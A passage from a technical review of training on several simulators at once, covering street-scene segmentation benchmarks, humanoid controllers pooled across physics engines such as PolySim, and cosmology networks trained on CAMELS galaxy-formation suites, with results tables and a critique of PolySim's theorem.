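| Plain network | 29.0 → 35.5 | 25.1 → 25.1 | 28.2 → 31.9 | +3.4 |
| Selective whitening | 36.6 → 37.7 | 35.2 → 34.1 | 40.3 → 38.5 | −0.6 |
| SHADE | 44.7 → 47.4 | 39.3 → 40.3 | 43.3 → 47.6 | +2.7 |
| TLDR | 46.5 → 48.8 | 42.6 → 42.6 | 46.2 → 47.8 | +1.3 |

SYNTHIA improved the plain network's results on Cityscapes and Mapillary but not on BDD100K, and it worsened the results of the network with selective whitening on two of the three datasets. SYNTHIA's towns look European, which may partly explain the gains on Cityscapes.

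Even the plain network's gain is hard to attribute to mixing. Choi and colleagues trained their single-source networks for 40,000 steps and their two-source networks for 110,000, and the combined dataset contained more images. Either difference could account for some of the 3.4 points.

Methods that use one renderer gained more on average than adding SYNTHIA, which gained 6.5, 0 and 3.8 points on the three targets. Selective whitening on GTA5 alone added 7.6, 10.1 and 12.2 points to the plain network. Choi and colleagues also list a method that repaints GTA5 images in styles taken from real pictures, which is close to randomised rendering. It gained 5.0, 5.4 and 8.5 points over its own baseline.

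Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues include networks trained on SYNTHIA alone, so their results don't show whether GTA5 is the best single simulator. In the survey *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), training on GTA5 gave the higher average for every method listed with both sources. For TLDR on a larger network, the averages were 47.1 for GTA5 and 38.5 for SYNTHIA. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the SYNTHIA averages cover only 16 classes, but the gap is large enough to make GTA5 the right baseline. The survey suggests that SYNTHIA's results are weaker because it is smaller, has a different viewpoint and is rendered at lower quality.

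### Three renderers, each tested alone

Gómez and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment with other sources. Synscapes is a set of 25,000 images modelled on Cityscapes, and UrbanSyn is their own set of 7,539. Both were rendered by path tracing, which simulates the paths of light rays and takes far longer than a game engine. UrbanSyn has new streets and objects and is not tailored to any real collection. The team trained networks on each source alone and on pools, with three runs per setting. The table gives their results for SegFormer, a transformer network.

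| Training images | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 47.8 | 41.2 | 53.3 |
| Synscapes | 54.3 | 37.2 | 51.0 |
| UrbanSyn | 63.3 | 41.3 | 58.8 |
| GTA5 + Synscapes | 64.2 | 47.8 | 61.2 |
| All three | 70.5 | 51.5 | 67.2 |
| Real photographs from the target collection | 81.5 | 61.5 | 79.5 |

The full pool beat the best single renderer by 7.2, 10.2 and 8.4 points, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.2. An older convolutional network, DeepLabV3+, gained 10.5, 6.4 and 12.6 points. Pooling also closed about two thirds of the gap between training on GTA5 and training on real images on Cityscapes, and about half of it on the other two targets.

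The best single renderer depended on the target. Training on the German-style Synscapes gave better results than training on GTA5 for Cityscapes, whose photographs are mostly German, but GTA5 gave better results for the American photographs of BDD100K. A developer who does not know where the cars will drive would have trouble choosing between them. On all three targets, training on both gave better results than training on either alone.

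Data quantity is unlikely to explain these gains. Every SegFormer network trained for 160,000 steps, although the combined pools contained more distinct images. UrbanSyn alone beat GTA5 on Cityscapes and Mapillary with less than a third as many images. Adding it to the other two enlarged the pool by 15 percent and raised the scores by 6.3, 3.7 and 6.0 points. Gómez and colleagues did not train on a pool cut down to the size of a single source, which would have tested the effect of quantity more directly.

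Compared with the better of the two datasets alone, training on both GTA5 and Synscapes raised SegFormer's score for some Cityscapes classes and lowered it for others. For trains, it scored 18.5 after training on GTA5, 16.4 after Synscapes and 61.3 after both. About 70 percent of Synscapes images contain trains, far more than in a real city, so the network may have learned cues from them that did not hold in GTA5. For traffic signs, it scored 21.5 after GTA5, 61.9 after Synscapes and 54.8 after both, because the weaker GTA5 data lowered the combined result.

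Gómez and colleagues shifted the colours of all their rendered images towards those of real photographs before training. The absolute scores are therefore probably higher than rendering alone would give, but the comparison between single renderers and pools is still fair because both used the same colour adjustment.

### Large pretrained models

Most of the recent progress on these benchmarks has come from starting with larger pretrained models. Researchers used to start from a small network trained to classify photographs. They now use large vision models such as DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, or EVA02, which combines that kind of training with CLIP's matching of images and captions. They often freeze the large model and train only a small adapter and a segmentation head on rendered images. The best average for training on GTA5 alone rose, according to the survey, from 48.0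 with a standard ResNet-101 to 68.3 with a large pretrained model, which is a larger gain than adding a second renderer has ever produced.

With such models, adding SYNTHIA to GTA5 no longer helps. The next table has the same format as the first. FAMix, SCSD and Zhu and colleagues' LASA all use CLIP. The last two rows come from *Set Pivot Learning* (2025), which tested both its own method and an adapter called Rein on EVA02.

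| Method | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Mapillary | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMix (CLIP) | 48.2 → 49.4 | 45.6 → 45.5 | 52.1 → 51.6 | +0.2 |
| SCSD (CLIP) | 51.7 → 52.4 | 44.7 → 45.3 | 57.0 → 56.6 | +0.3 |
| LASA (CLIP) | 55.9 → 55.8 | 50.2 → 51.7 | 58.6 → 57.8 | +0.2 |
| Rein (EVA02) | 65.3 → 63.5 | 60.5 → 60.7 | 64.9 → 63.9 | −0.9 |
| Set Pivot Learning (EVA02) | 66.7 → 64.8 | 61.7 → 62.0 | 65.8 → 65.1 | −0.8 |

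All these changes are within the range of differences that Gómez and colleagues saw between runs of the same network, so the safest reading is that SYNTHIA had no effect. On the three real collections, LASA's average was 0.2 points higher with both sources than with GTA5 alone. The published averages differ by 2.6 points (52.48 for GTA5 and 55.11 for both sources), but they aren't comparable because the first also includes a test on SYNTHIA.

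The linear example, in which a noisier true feature led to more reliance on the artefact, suggests why. Features learned from millions of real photographs identify a car much more reliably than features learned from a video game, so a network that has them relies less on GTA5's peculiarities and a second renderer has less to correct. SYNTHIA also takes up training steps. If a network draws images at random from the pool, about 27 percent come from SYNTHIA, the weaker source.

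A better renderer can still help. *Rein++* (2025) used a revised version of Rein to compare training on GTA5 alone with training on GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn together. With the large version of DINOv2, adding the other two datasets raised the scores from 70.7 to 78.5 on Cityscapes, from 61.1 to 61.5 on BDD100K and from 70.8 to 74.9 on Mapillary. The other pretrained models it tested showed a similar pattern, although one lost 0.8 points on BDD100K.

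This experiment has no network trained on UrbanSyn alone, so it cannot separate the effect of mixing from that of including a better source. The pattern of gains points towards the better source. In the SegFormer results of Gómez and colleagues, UrbanSyn alone beat GTA5 alone by 15.5 points on Cityscapes, 0.1 on BDD100K and 5.5 on Mapillary, and the gains here were likewise large, almost zero and moderate. Pooling all three of their renderers instead gave its largest gain over UrbanSyn alone on BDD100K. The comparison is only suggestive, because Rein++ used SYNTHIA in place of Synscapes.

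*MC-PanDA++* (2026) provides separate evidence that the quality of a source still matters with pretrained features. Its task is related but also requires separating individual cars and people, and its networks adapt to unlabelled photographs from the target. Replacing SYNTHIA with UrbanSyn, while keeping DINOv2, raised the score by 11.3 points out of 100 on Cityscapes and 8.0 on Mapillary. UrbanSyn is the smaller set, so the improvement did not come from more images.

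Extra renderers also seem to help more when more of the network can change during training. Of the five pretrained models that *Rein++* tests both with all their weights trainable and with them frozen, four gained more from SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn when unfrozen. DINOv2's large version, for instance, gained 6.2 points on average when unfrozen and 4.4 when frozen. One explanation is that a network that can change more learns more of GTA5's artefacts, so it has more to unlearn.

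These experiments don't show whether several good renderers beat the best of them when a large pretrained model supplies the features, which is what a developer in 2026 would find most useful to know. Answering this would require applying the design of Gómez and colleagues, with each renderer tested alone, to DINOv2 or a similar model. GTA5 remains a common training source, and *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) trains on it using combined features from CLIP and DINOv2.

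### Testing on photographs instead of another renderer

Street scenes let researchers check how well a test on a held-out simulator predicts performance on real photographs. Choi and colleagues tested their GTA5-trained networks on both SYNTHIA and real photographs. The plain network scored 73.5 on unseen GTA5 images, 26.2 on SYNTHIA and between 25 and 29 on the real collections. The SYNTHIA test therefore predicted the network's poor performance on real photographs fairly well.

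Testing on SYNTHIA was much less useful for measuring improvement. Selective whitening raised the score on SYNTHIA by only 2.1 points, compared with 7.6 to 12.2 points on photographs. A developer who had only the two simulators might have dropped the method because the gain looked too small.

Scores on a held-out simulator can also put methods in the wrong order for real photographs. In Zhu and colleagues' list, SAN-SAW scored 30.8 on SYNTHIA after training on GTA5, and SHADE scored 28.4. But SHADE scored higher on all three real collections, by 4.9 points on Cityscapes, 1.9 on BDD100K and 1.5 on Mapillary. The rankings agree better when the differences are large, since LASA and SCSD, the two methods with the best scores on SYNTHIA, also had the best averages on photographs.

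Training on rendered images still gave slightly worse results than training on far fewer real photographs. In *Rein++*, a DINOv2 network trained on more than 40,000 images from three renderers scored 61.5 on BDD100K and 74.9 on Mapillary. The same kind of network scored 65.0 and about 76 when trained on the 2,975 labelled photographs of Cityscapes, which all come from one part of the world.

The real test data also have faults. Gómez and colleagues found that only seven of the 1,000 test images in BDD100K have pixels labelled as trains. Two of the seven are mislabelled, and the other five are extremely difficult. Even networks trained on BDD100K score zero on this class, which lowers every average by up to five points. The three real collections are also not entirely unseen, because researchers have compared dozens of methods on them. A team can pick the design that scores best on these photographs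 without training on any of them.

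## Robots: training one controller in several physics engines

The right action for a robot can differ between physics engines because the engine determines what happens when the robot acts, whereas changing the renderer rarely changes whether an image shows a car. Physics errors also accumulate, because each simulated state is the starting point for the next. For example, a foot that lands a centimetre out of place shifts the robot's balance for the following step. Simulator artefacts are therefore more likely to change the rule a model should learn in robotics than in image recognition, and when they do, a model that can tell the simulators apart keeps their artefacts.

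The main experiment is PolySim (October 2025), in which Lei and colleagues trained one humanoid controller in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis at the same time and tested it in MuJoCo.

### How PolySim combines the engines

Software for switching between engines already existed. RoboVerse's *Cross-Simulator Support* describes MetaSim, an interface that runs the same task code on MuJoCo, IsaacSim, IsaacGym, Genesis, PyBullet and others. LeCAR Lab's HumanoidVerse toolkit does something similar for humanoids. RoboVerse's *Humanoid Locomotion* describes training a controller, checking it across several simulators, and then deploying it on the robot. According to Lei and colleagues, neither toolkit trains one controller in several engines within a single run.

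In PolySim, each engine simulates its own copies of the robot. At every control step, the controller reads the robot's state and sends a command to each joint, the engine computes the resulting movement, and a score measures how closely the body follows a reference motion. PolySim updates the shared controller once after each batch of attempts from all the engines. Each engine runs as a separate process, and the data stay on the graphics cards.

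A layer called the simulator router gives every engine the same robot description, masses, gravity, time step, motor gains, and friction and contact settings, as far as each engine allows. It also converts their outputs to a common layout and frame of reference, and their angles to radians. This removes differences that have nothing to do with physics, such as one engine taking commands in degrees. The remaining differences come from the contact solvers and time-stepping methods, and PolySim treats them as useful variation.

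The three simulators are not fully independent. IsaacGym and IsaacSim both come from NVIDIA and use its PhysX engine. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of simulators that run on graphics cards, lists Genesis as having a custom engine. The mixture therefore contains two families of physics code, which matters because averaging works best when the simulators' errors are independent.

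Pooling also slows training. One iteration takes 5.0 seconds with all three engines, 4.7 seconds with Genesis alone and 2.1 seconds with IsaacGym alone. A run of 20,000 iterations, the length Lei and colleagues used for the hardest motions, would take about 28 hours with all three engines and 12 hours with IsaacGym alone.

### The test in MuJoCo

Lei and colleagues trained controllers on 14 motions and counted an attempt as a failure if the average position error of the body parts ever exceeded half a metre. They used no parameter randomisation in this test. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of controllers trained in a single engine.

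| Training engine | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32.1 | 22.9 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 60.0 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 100 | 12.1 |

Every controller did very well in its own engine and much worse in most others. The poor transfer between IsaacGym and IsaacSim is surprising because both run PhysX. Different versions, default settings or motor models could explain it. The controllers may also have been so finely tuned to one engine that small differences made them fall, which is likely when training includes no randomisation.

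The controller trained in all three engines had a success rate of 56.4 percent in MuJoCo. That was 52.8 points higher than the controller trained only in IsaacSim, which is the headline gain, and 6.4 points higher than the one trained only in IsaacGym. It also had lower position and velocity errors than any single-engine controller, but not the lowest acceleration error.

The same experiments include other held-out tests, since a controller trained in two engines can be tested in the third. The next table compares each pool of engines with the best single engine in it.

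| Test engine | Best single engine in the pool | Pool | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | IsaacSim, 14.3 | IsaacSim + Genesis, 40.0 | +25.7 |
| IsaacSim | Genesis, 72.1 | IsaacGym + Genesis, 82.9 | +10.8 |
| MuJoCo | Genesis, 12.1 | IsaacSim + Genesis, 10.0 | −2.1 |
| MuJoCo | IsaacGym, 50.0 | All three, 56.4 | +6.4 |

The pooled controller beat the best single-engine controller from the same pool in three of the four comparisons. The largest gain, in IsaacGym, is better evidence for pooling than the headline number because it shows that a controller can learn something from two engines that it learns from neither alone. The IsaacSim evidence is mixed. The pooled controller succeeded more often than the Genesis controller but followed the motions less accurately, with an average position error of 181 mm against 151 mm. In MuJoCo, most of the three-engine result probably comes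 from IsaacGym, because the pool without it reached 10 percent and IsaacGym alone reached 50 percent.

The gain of 6.4 points over IsaacGym could easily be chance. All the published rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 140, which suggests ten attempts at each of the 14 motions. If so, the mixture succeeded 79 times and IsaacGym 70 times, a gap smaller than the ten attempts at a single motion. The standard error of the difference would be about six points if all the attempts were independent. Attempts by the same controller at the same motion are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

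The lack of repeat runs with different seeds adds to this uncertainty, because single runs in this field can be very misleading. *PhySA* (2026), a study of reward design for humanoid walking, found in one run that its method lowered joint acceleration by 59.5 percent. A repeat with three runs showed a reduction of 7.2 percent, which was not statistically significant. When the method was moved to an Isaac simulator, the reduction was 2.2 percent.

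Fixing the seed does not always solve the problem, because simulators that run on graphics cards can give different outputs for identical inputs. Zhang and colleagues found marked differences between runs, and between parallel copies within a run, that started from the same conditions. They also built a physical version of one of their tests, in which a steel ball rolls down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes, and measured how far, on average, the simulated cubes would have to move to match the real ones. The closest simulator was ManiSkill, which uses PhysX, at 2.5 cm, followed by MJX, a version of MuJoCo, at 4.0 cm. Even a perfect simulator would show some distance, because 16 real collisions are a small sample. But the ranking illustrates that testing in MuJoCo, as PolySim does, is not a substitute for testing in reality.

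### Sequential training and randomisation

One alternative to pooling is to train a controller in one engine and then continue training it in another. Lei and colleagues compared the two approaches on five motions. On engines not used in training, sequential training raised success over single-engine training by only 3.5 points in IsaacSim and 4.9 in Genesis, and lowered it in IsaacGym and MuJoCo. When the test engine was among those used in training, training in three engines in turn gave lower success than training in two, by 10.7 points in IsaacGym and 0.6 in Genesis.

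They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network's updates for a new task overwrite what it learned on an old one. A pooled controller avoids this because every update includes data from all the engines. In their example of a forward jump, only the pooled controller completed the motion in MuJoCo.

The comparison with parameter randomisation covers one motion, called Kobe. Controllers trained in IsaacGym or IsaacSim with randomised settings succeeded in 10 percent of attempts in MuJoCo. A controller trained in both engines also succeeded in 10 percent, though its position error was about a third lower. Adding Genesis raised the success rate to 100 percent. The improvement could come from Genesis alone, because the comparison has no controller trained in Genesis with randomisation. Training in Genesis without randomisation gave poor results in MuJoCo over the 14 motions,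 which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for a single motion.

The Kobe result also shows that success rates can change abruptly. A controller either keeps its balance through the hardest moment of a motion or falls, so a small change in robustness can move the rate from 10 to 100 percent or back. An average over 14 motions can therefore depend mostly on two or three of them.

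### The real robot

Lei and colleagues ran trials on a real Unitree G1, choosing motions on which simulation and reality differ a lot. They trained controllers in several combinations of engines with added parameter randomisation, and all of the controllers succeeded.

These trials did not include a controller trained in a single engine, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of pooling. The randomisation alone might have been enough. The paper also does not report the number of attempts or the tracking errors for the real robot. Every combination worked, so the trials cannot be used to rank them, whereas the success rates in MuJoCo ranged from 10 to 56 percent.

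Skills learned in a single simulator can also carry over to another. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) trained a model only in the LIBERO simulator, with a one-armed robot, and tested it in the RoboDojo environment, with a two-armed robot. The model's success rate at picking up objects rose from 10.7 percent before training to 39.9 percent after. Its success rate at aligning blocks rose only from 13.0 to 17.0 percent, perhaps because that task requires more precision.

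*Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) trained a controller in PhysX to pick up mugs by the handle, and the controller kept most of its ability in another engine, Newton. But the Newton test used simplified shapes for the fingers and handle, and a standard lifting movement took over once the fingers touched the handle on both sides, so the test left out much of the contact physics on which engines differ. Neither study trained a comparison model in several simulators, so they show that one simulator can be enough for some skills, but not whether several would have been better.

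### The theorem

Lei and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a mixture of engines should be closer to reality than any single one. Let T_0(s, a) be the probability distribution of the next state when a real robot in state s takes action a, and let T_i(s, a) be the same distribution in simulator i. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one into the other. The error of simulator i is its largest distance from reality over all states and actions:

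Δ_i = max W(T_0(s, a), T_i(s, a)).

They define the gap of a simulator as the largest difference, over all the controllers considered, between a controller's expected total score in that simulator and in reality. A lemma then gives

gap of simulator i ≤ C·Δ_i, with C = γL/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount on future rewards and L measures how sharply the expected score can change with the state. With γ = 0.99, C is 99 times L, so a small error at each step can produce a large gap over a long task.

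A mixture with weights w_i has the dynamics T_Q = Σ w_i·T_i, and the set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the simulators. Let ε be the error of the best mixture in the hull. If ε is smaller than every Δ_i, the bound C·ε is smaller than the bound for any single simulator. According to the theorem, the best mixture then also has a smaller gap.

Lei and colleagues assume that ε is smaller than every Δ_i but do not measure it. The assumption fails when the simulators err in the same direction. In the linear example with artefacts of strength 1 and 0.5, the point of the hull closest to the true value of 0 is 0.5, which is one of the two simulators.

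Choosing the mixture weights is a separate problem. The proof covers only the mixture closest to the real dynamics, T_0, and a developer would have to know those dynamics to find it. An equal mixture of a good engine and a bad one can easily be further from reality than the good engine alone.

Mixing engines is less favourable than the paper's illustration suggests, because T_Q mixes their probabilities rather than their outcomes. The illustration shows reality as a point surrounded by simulators, so that a point between them lies closer to it. Suppose that a real foot stays where it is, while one engine moves it a centimetre forward and another a centimetre back. The equal mixture moves it a centimetre forward half the time and a centimetre back the other half, so it is still a centimetre from the truth on average. Whenever the real outcome is certain, the mixture's distance from it is exactly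 the weighted average of the engines' distances, so opposite errors do not cancel.

For nearly deterministic physics, the theorem's premise can still hold if the engines are accurate in different situations. For example, one engine might be wrong by a centimetre when a foot slides and exact when it sticks, while the other is the reverse. Each has a worst error of one centimetre, but an equal mixture of the two has a worst error of half a centimetre.

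A smaller upper bound on the gap doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. Suppose engine A errs only when the robot waves a hand, which doesn't affect the score, and engine B errs only when a foot slides, which does. If the two never happen together, the mixture has a smaller worst error than either engine. Yet engine A has no gap, while the mixture inherits part of B's. The proof excludes cases like this by assuming that the bound is tight for the best single engine, meaning that some controller's score is off by the full amount of the bound.

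Finally, the theorem describes a different procedure from the one PolySim uses. Under T_Q, a new engine is drawn at every time step. In PolySim's training, each attempt stays in one engine, so the mixture averages the engines' scores. If a controller would score 10 in reality, the average is exactly right when it scores 14 in one engine and 6 in another, but when it scores 14 and 12, the average of 13 is further from the truth than the second engine's score alone. Staying in one engine also lets a controller with access to recent observations infer which engine it is in and use the habits suited to that engine, as the p(k|x) formula predicts. It could not do this if the engine were redrawn at every step.

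These objections concern the proof, and the gains in the held-out tests do not depend on it. A simpler and better explanation for the gains is that a behaviour loses score if it fails in any of the training engines.

### Blending the engines' contact responses

*PaletteSim* (Son, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up so far, addresses the possibility that no engine in the mixture is right. It points out that every attempt in PolySim obeys the contact model of one engine. If none of the engines describes how a real foot meets a real floor, switching between them does not help. *PaletteSim* trained a neural network to act as a simulator, using 251,000 trajectories from MuJoCo, PhysX, PyBullet and RaiSim. It did not repeat the PolySim experiments.

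The simulator uses ordinary mechanics to calculate how the bodies would move without contact. The network then predicts how contacts and joint limits shift points on the bodies' surfaces. Along with the scene, it receives two numbers that select the style of contact. These numbers define a point in a plane, and each engine is assigned a quarter of that plane during training. Afterwards, a user can pick any point, including those near the borders between quarters, where the contact response lies between those of the engines.

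This differs from pooled training because the network's input identifies the engine that produced each example, but it deals with two of the theorem's weaknesses. It blends outcomes, so if a foot slides too far in one engine and not far enough in another, the blend can give the right distance. Son and colleagues also fit the blend to real measurements, adjusting the two numbers and physical settings such as friction until the simulated motion matches a recorded one.

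In one recorded toss of a box, the closest landing point from any of the original engines, at any mass tested, was 7.0 mm from the real one, while the fitted blend missed by 0.10 mm. This comparison favours the blend, because a simulator with extra adjustable inputs will nearly always match the motion it was fitted to more closely. On recordings not used for fitting, which are a better test, the blend's prediction error was 20.4 percent lower than that of the best single-engine setting for a walking G1, and 8.1 percent lower for tossed boxes. Training on four engines also gave lower errors than training on MuJoCo alone.

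These tests compare simulation with reality and include a single-engine baseline, so they are stronger evidence for using several engines than PolySim's tests. However, they measure the simulator's accuracy rather than the performance of controllers trained in it, although a walking controller trained in PaletteSim did work on a real G1. The method also needs recordings of the real system, which pooled training does not. It cannot correct a bias shared by all four engines, and Son and colleagues give bending bodies and play in the motors as examples of effects it cannot capture.

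### Mixing simulated and real data

Developers who have some real data can mix it with simulated data, which is called co-training. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on six real tasks in which co-training raised the average success rate from 45 to 83 percent. Co-training is informative about pooling simulators because it also trains one model on sources that disagree, and researchers can observe which source the model follows.

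Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, trained a robot arm with a human-like hand to pick objects off a moving belt and sort them by colour. With 100 human demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 52 percent of 50 real trials. Adding about 1,500 simulated episodes raised this to 86 percent. They also varied the quality of the simulated data. Calibrating the simulator carefully to the real robot and cameras added 18 percentage points on average, and basing the simulated movements on human ones instead of a motion planner added 10.

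Liu and colleagues conclude that the trained policies follow real behaviour in states that the real data cover and simulated behaviour elsewhere, rather than blending the two. In one trial, the robot approached an object as a human demonstrator would and missed it. It then sped backwards along the belt to catch the object, in the fast, direct style of the motion planner. The human data contained few such recoveries because the team had discarded failed demonstrations.

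To make the switch easier to see, they trained another policy with only 10 real demonstrations and uncalibrated simulated data. In a trial they selected, the policy's camera images moved away from those of the real demonstrations, and it began to grasp with two fingers, as the planner did. It never released the object. This is what we would expect from the p(k|x) formula.

The evidence for this mechanism is thin. Liu and colleagues studied one task, many of their confidence intervals overlap, and they describe the selected trials as illustrations. Their attempts to trace individual actions back to real or simulated data were unreliable. The advantage of fully calibrated, human-like data over data with neither property also fell from 28 points to 10 when they started from a large pretrained model. Pretraining similarly reduced the benefit of adding a second renderer in street scenes.

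For physics engines, the result suggests that pooling works best when the engines put the robot in the same situations. PolySim meets this condition fairly well, because every engine simulates the same robot performing the same motions, and the controller receives the same kind of observations. But the engines will still produce different accidents. If a foot slips far enough to cause a stumble in only one engine, the controller will learn to recover from stumbles only under that engine's contact errors.

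### When a cleaner simulator trains better

Pooling and randomisation both make training more varied, which makes learning harder. For example, adding Genesis to a mixture of IsaacGym and IsaacSim lowered PolySim's success rate in IsaacGym from 100 to 92.9 percent. A study of computer games shows that this added difficulty can outweigh the benefit of training in the test conditions.

In *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2025), Bono, Madan and colleagues rebuilt small versions of the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and calculated the probability of every possible move from every state. They made noisy versions by adding new random numbers to these probabilities before each game, so a ghost in Pac-Man might occasionally jump to a place the rules do not allow. One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the clean game, and then both played the noisy game.

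Across 60 variants of the three games, agents trained without noise often scored higher than those trained with it, averaged over 500 agents per condition. The same happened in some variants where the change was systematic, such as ghosts that teleport. No agent can do better in the noisy game than one that has found its best strategy, so the effect must come from imperfect learning. Within 1,000 training games, agents learned more from the clean version. The paper's title compares this to practising tennis indoors before playing in the wind.

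The advantage depended on exploration. The agents trained without noise did as well or better when both groups had tried mostly the same actions in the same states, but worse when the noisy game led to situations that the clean game rarely produced. A varied set of simulators should help most in the second case, because each engine can supply situations that the others lack.

The games differ greatly from humanoid control. The main experiments used agents that store a separate value for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with dozens of continuous joint angles, though Bono and colleagues also ran a version with neural networks. The noise was mostly random disturbance around the correct rules, so the clean game had no artefact to learn. A physics engine still has artefacts without noise. In an engine where feet creep, a controller trained without randomisation can rely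 on the creep more precisely than one trained with randomisation, which may be why the single-engine controllers in PolySim transferred so badly.

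## Cosmology: estimating parameters from several galaxy-formation codes

Cosmologists have no labelled real data to train on, because there is only one observable universe and nobody can look up its true parameters. They train networks on simulated universes whose parameters they chose, hoping to apply the networks to surveys of the real sky. Most of these studies estimate two parameters. The matter density Ωm is the average density of matter divided by the critical density, at which space is flat. The clumpiness σ8 is the typical fractional variation in matter density between spheres about 39 million light years in radius. Measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, put Ωm at about 0.31 and σ8 at about 0.81.

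The main source of training data is CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations), which *Cosmology with one galaxy* (2026) puts at over 16,000 simulated universes. Each first-generation simulation follows a cube about 120 million light years wide from the early universe to today. CAMELS groups its simulations into suites, one for each galaxy-formation code, and the best known are IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid and EAGLE. The suites have the same box size, resolution and parameter ranges, so CAMELS is well suited to testing whether training on several simulators helps.

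### What the codes share and where they differ

All the codes compute gravity and the flow of gas from the same physical laws. They cannot follow individual stars or black holes, because each element of gas starts with a mass of about 19 million Suns. According to *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026), CAMELS does not reliably resolve anything smaller than about 5,000 light years. Each code therefore adds approximate recipes for how gas turns into stars, and for *feedback*, in which exploding stars and black holes heat gas and blow it out of galaxies.

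The recipes differ a great deal. *The CAMELS project* (Ni, Genel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Astrid suite and compared it with IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. In SIMBA, jets from black holes push 40 percent of the gas more than three million light years away from the dark matter it started next to. In Astrid, about 10 percent of the gas moves that far. The rules for creating black holes also differ. SIMBA places one in a galaxy once the galaxy's stars pass a certain mass, whereas IllustrisTNG and Astrid use the mass of the surrounding clump of dark matter, called a halo.

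Each of the four suites includes 1,000 simulations in which Ωm ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and σ8 from 0.6 to 1.0. In IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid, four feedback settings also vary, two for exploding stars and two for black holes. Each suite therefore already randomises parameters, and pooling suites adds different galaxy-formation recipes, which randomisation within one suite cannot provide.

The codes are not independent, however. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) point out in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* that IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid all tie the winds from exploding stars to properties of the whole galaxy or halo. The SIMBA and Astrid codes both descend from an older code, GADGET-3. The teams also tuned their recipes to similar observations of nearby galaxies. This tuning makes the codes agree on quantities astronomers have measured, but it doesn't guarantee that they are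 right about anything else. Nagamine and colleagues conclude that the range of feedback physics in CAMELS may be narrower than the variety of codes suggests.

### Training on one suite and on two

How well a network transfers from one suite to another depends on its input. An earlier convolutional network, trained on IllustrisTNG maps of all matter, most of which is dark, estimated Ωm and σ8 about as well on SIMBA as on IllustrisTNG. A network trained on SIMBA transferred similarly well to IllustrisTNG. Ni and colleagues then ran the IllustrisTNG-trained network on Astrid. It still recovered Ωm, but its σ8 estimates were wrong, and it made a similar error on another code, Magneticum.

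This failure was surprising because Astrid's matter maps look more like those of IllustrisTNG than SIMBA's do. Ni and colleagues speculate that the network relied on some complex feature, possibly a numerical one, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA share and the other two codes lack. Their result shows that testing on one held-out simulator can mislead, since a team with only SIMBA to test on would have concluded that the network was robust.

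Maps of gas temperature are harder, because feedback heats gas directly. Networks trained on IllustrisTNG temperature maps failed on SIMBA, and vice versa. Ni and colleagues trained a network on both suites together, and it did well on both. It did worse on Astrid, especially for σ8, but still outperformed both of the networks trained on a single suite. However, combining the suites also doubled the number of simulations, and Ni and colleagues did not test a combined set the size of one suite.

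A flexible network that can tell which simulator produced a map may learn a separate rule for each simulator. Ni and colleagues considered whether their pooled network had done this by sorting each map into "IllustrisTNG-like" or "SIMBA-like". They think not, because it was often accurate on individual Astrid maps where both single-suite networks were biased. This rules out a network that picks one of the two rules for each map. But a weighted average of the two rules could also be accurate on such maps if the rules erred in opposite directions, so the network may still have kept information about the source.

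Ni and colleagues recommend training and testing on as diverse a set of galaxy-formation models as possible. They add that training on more suites does not guarantee that a network will work on a new one, and that methods designed for robustness are promising.

### An invariance penalty

Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, the "model-insensitive estimator" MIEST, in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*. They trained it on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA and tested it on Astrid and EAGLE. Its input is a map of neutral hydrogen, which radio telescopes such as the Square Kilometre Array are meant to observe. Every simulation provides 15 maps, each covering a slice one fifth as thick as the simulation box.

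MIEST has four parts:

- a convolutional network that turns the map into a list of numbers;
- an encoder that condenses this list into an internal representation, Z;
- a regressor that reads Z and outputs an estimate and an uncertainty for each parameter;
- a classifier that reads Z and guesses which suite the map came from.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first step, the classifier stays fixed while the other three parts change to reduce

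L = J₁ + J₂ − βH + γI.

Here J₁ is the squared error of the estimates and J₂ the error of the stated uncertainties. H is the classifier's cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier guesses badly. Because H has a minus sign, training favours a Z from which the classifier cannot identify the suite. I is the mutual information between the map and Z, so the last term reduces the information Z keeps about the map. The second step updates only the classifier, which learns to detect any traces of the simulator left in Z. If the process works perfectly, Z has the same distribution for both suites and the classifier can only guess.

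Making the two distributions equal is safe here because the parameters cover the same ranges in both suites. If the SIMBA simulations had covered only high values of Ωm, a representation that hid which suite a simulation came from would also have to hide some information about Ωm. The design of CAMELS avoids this problem, but a developer who pools existing simulators may not be able to.

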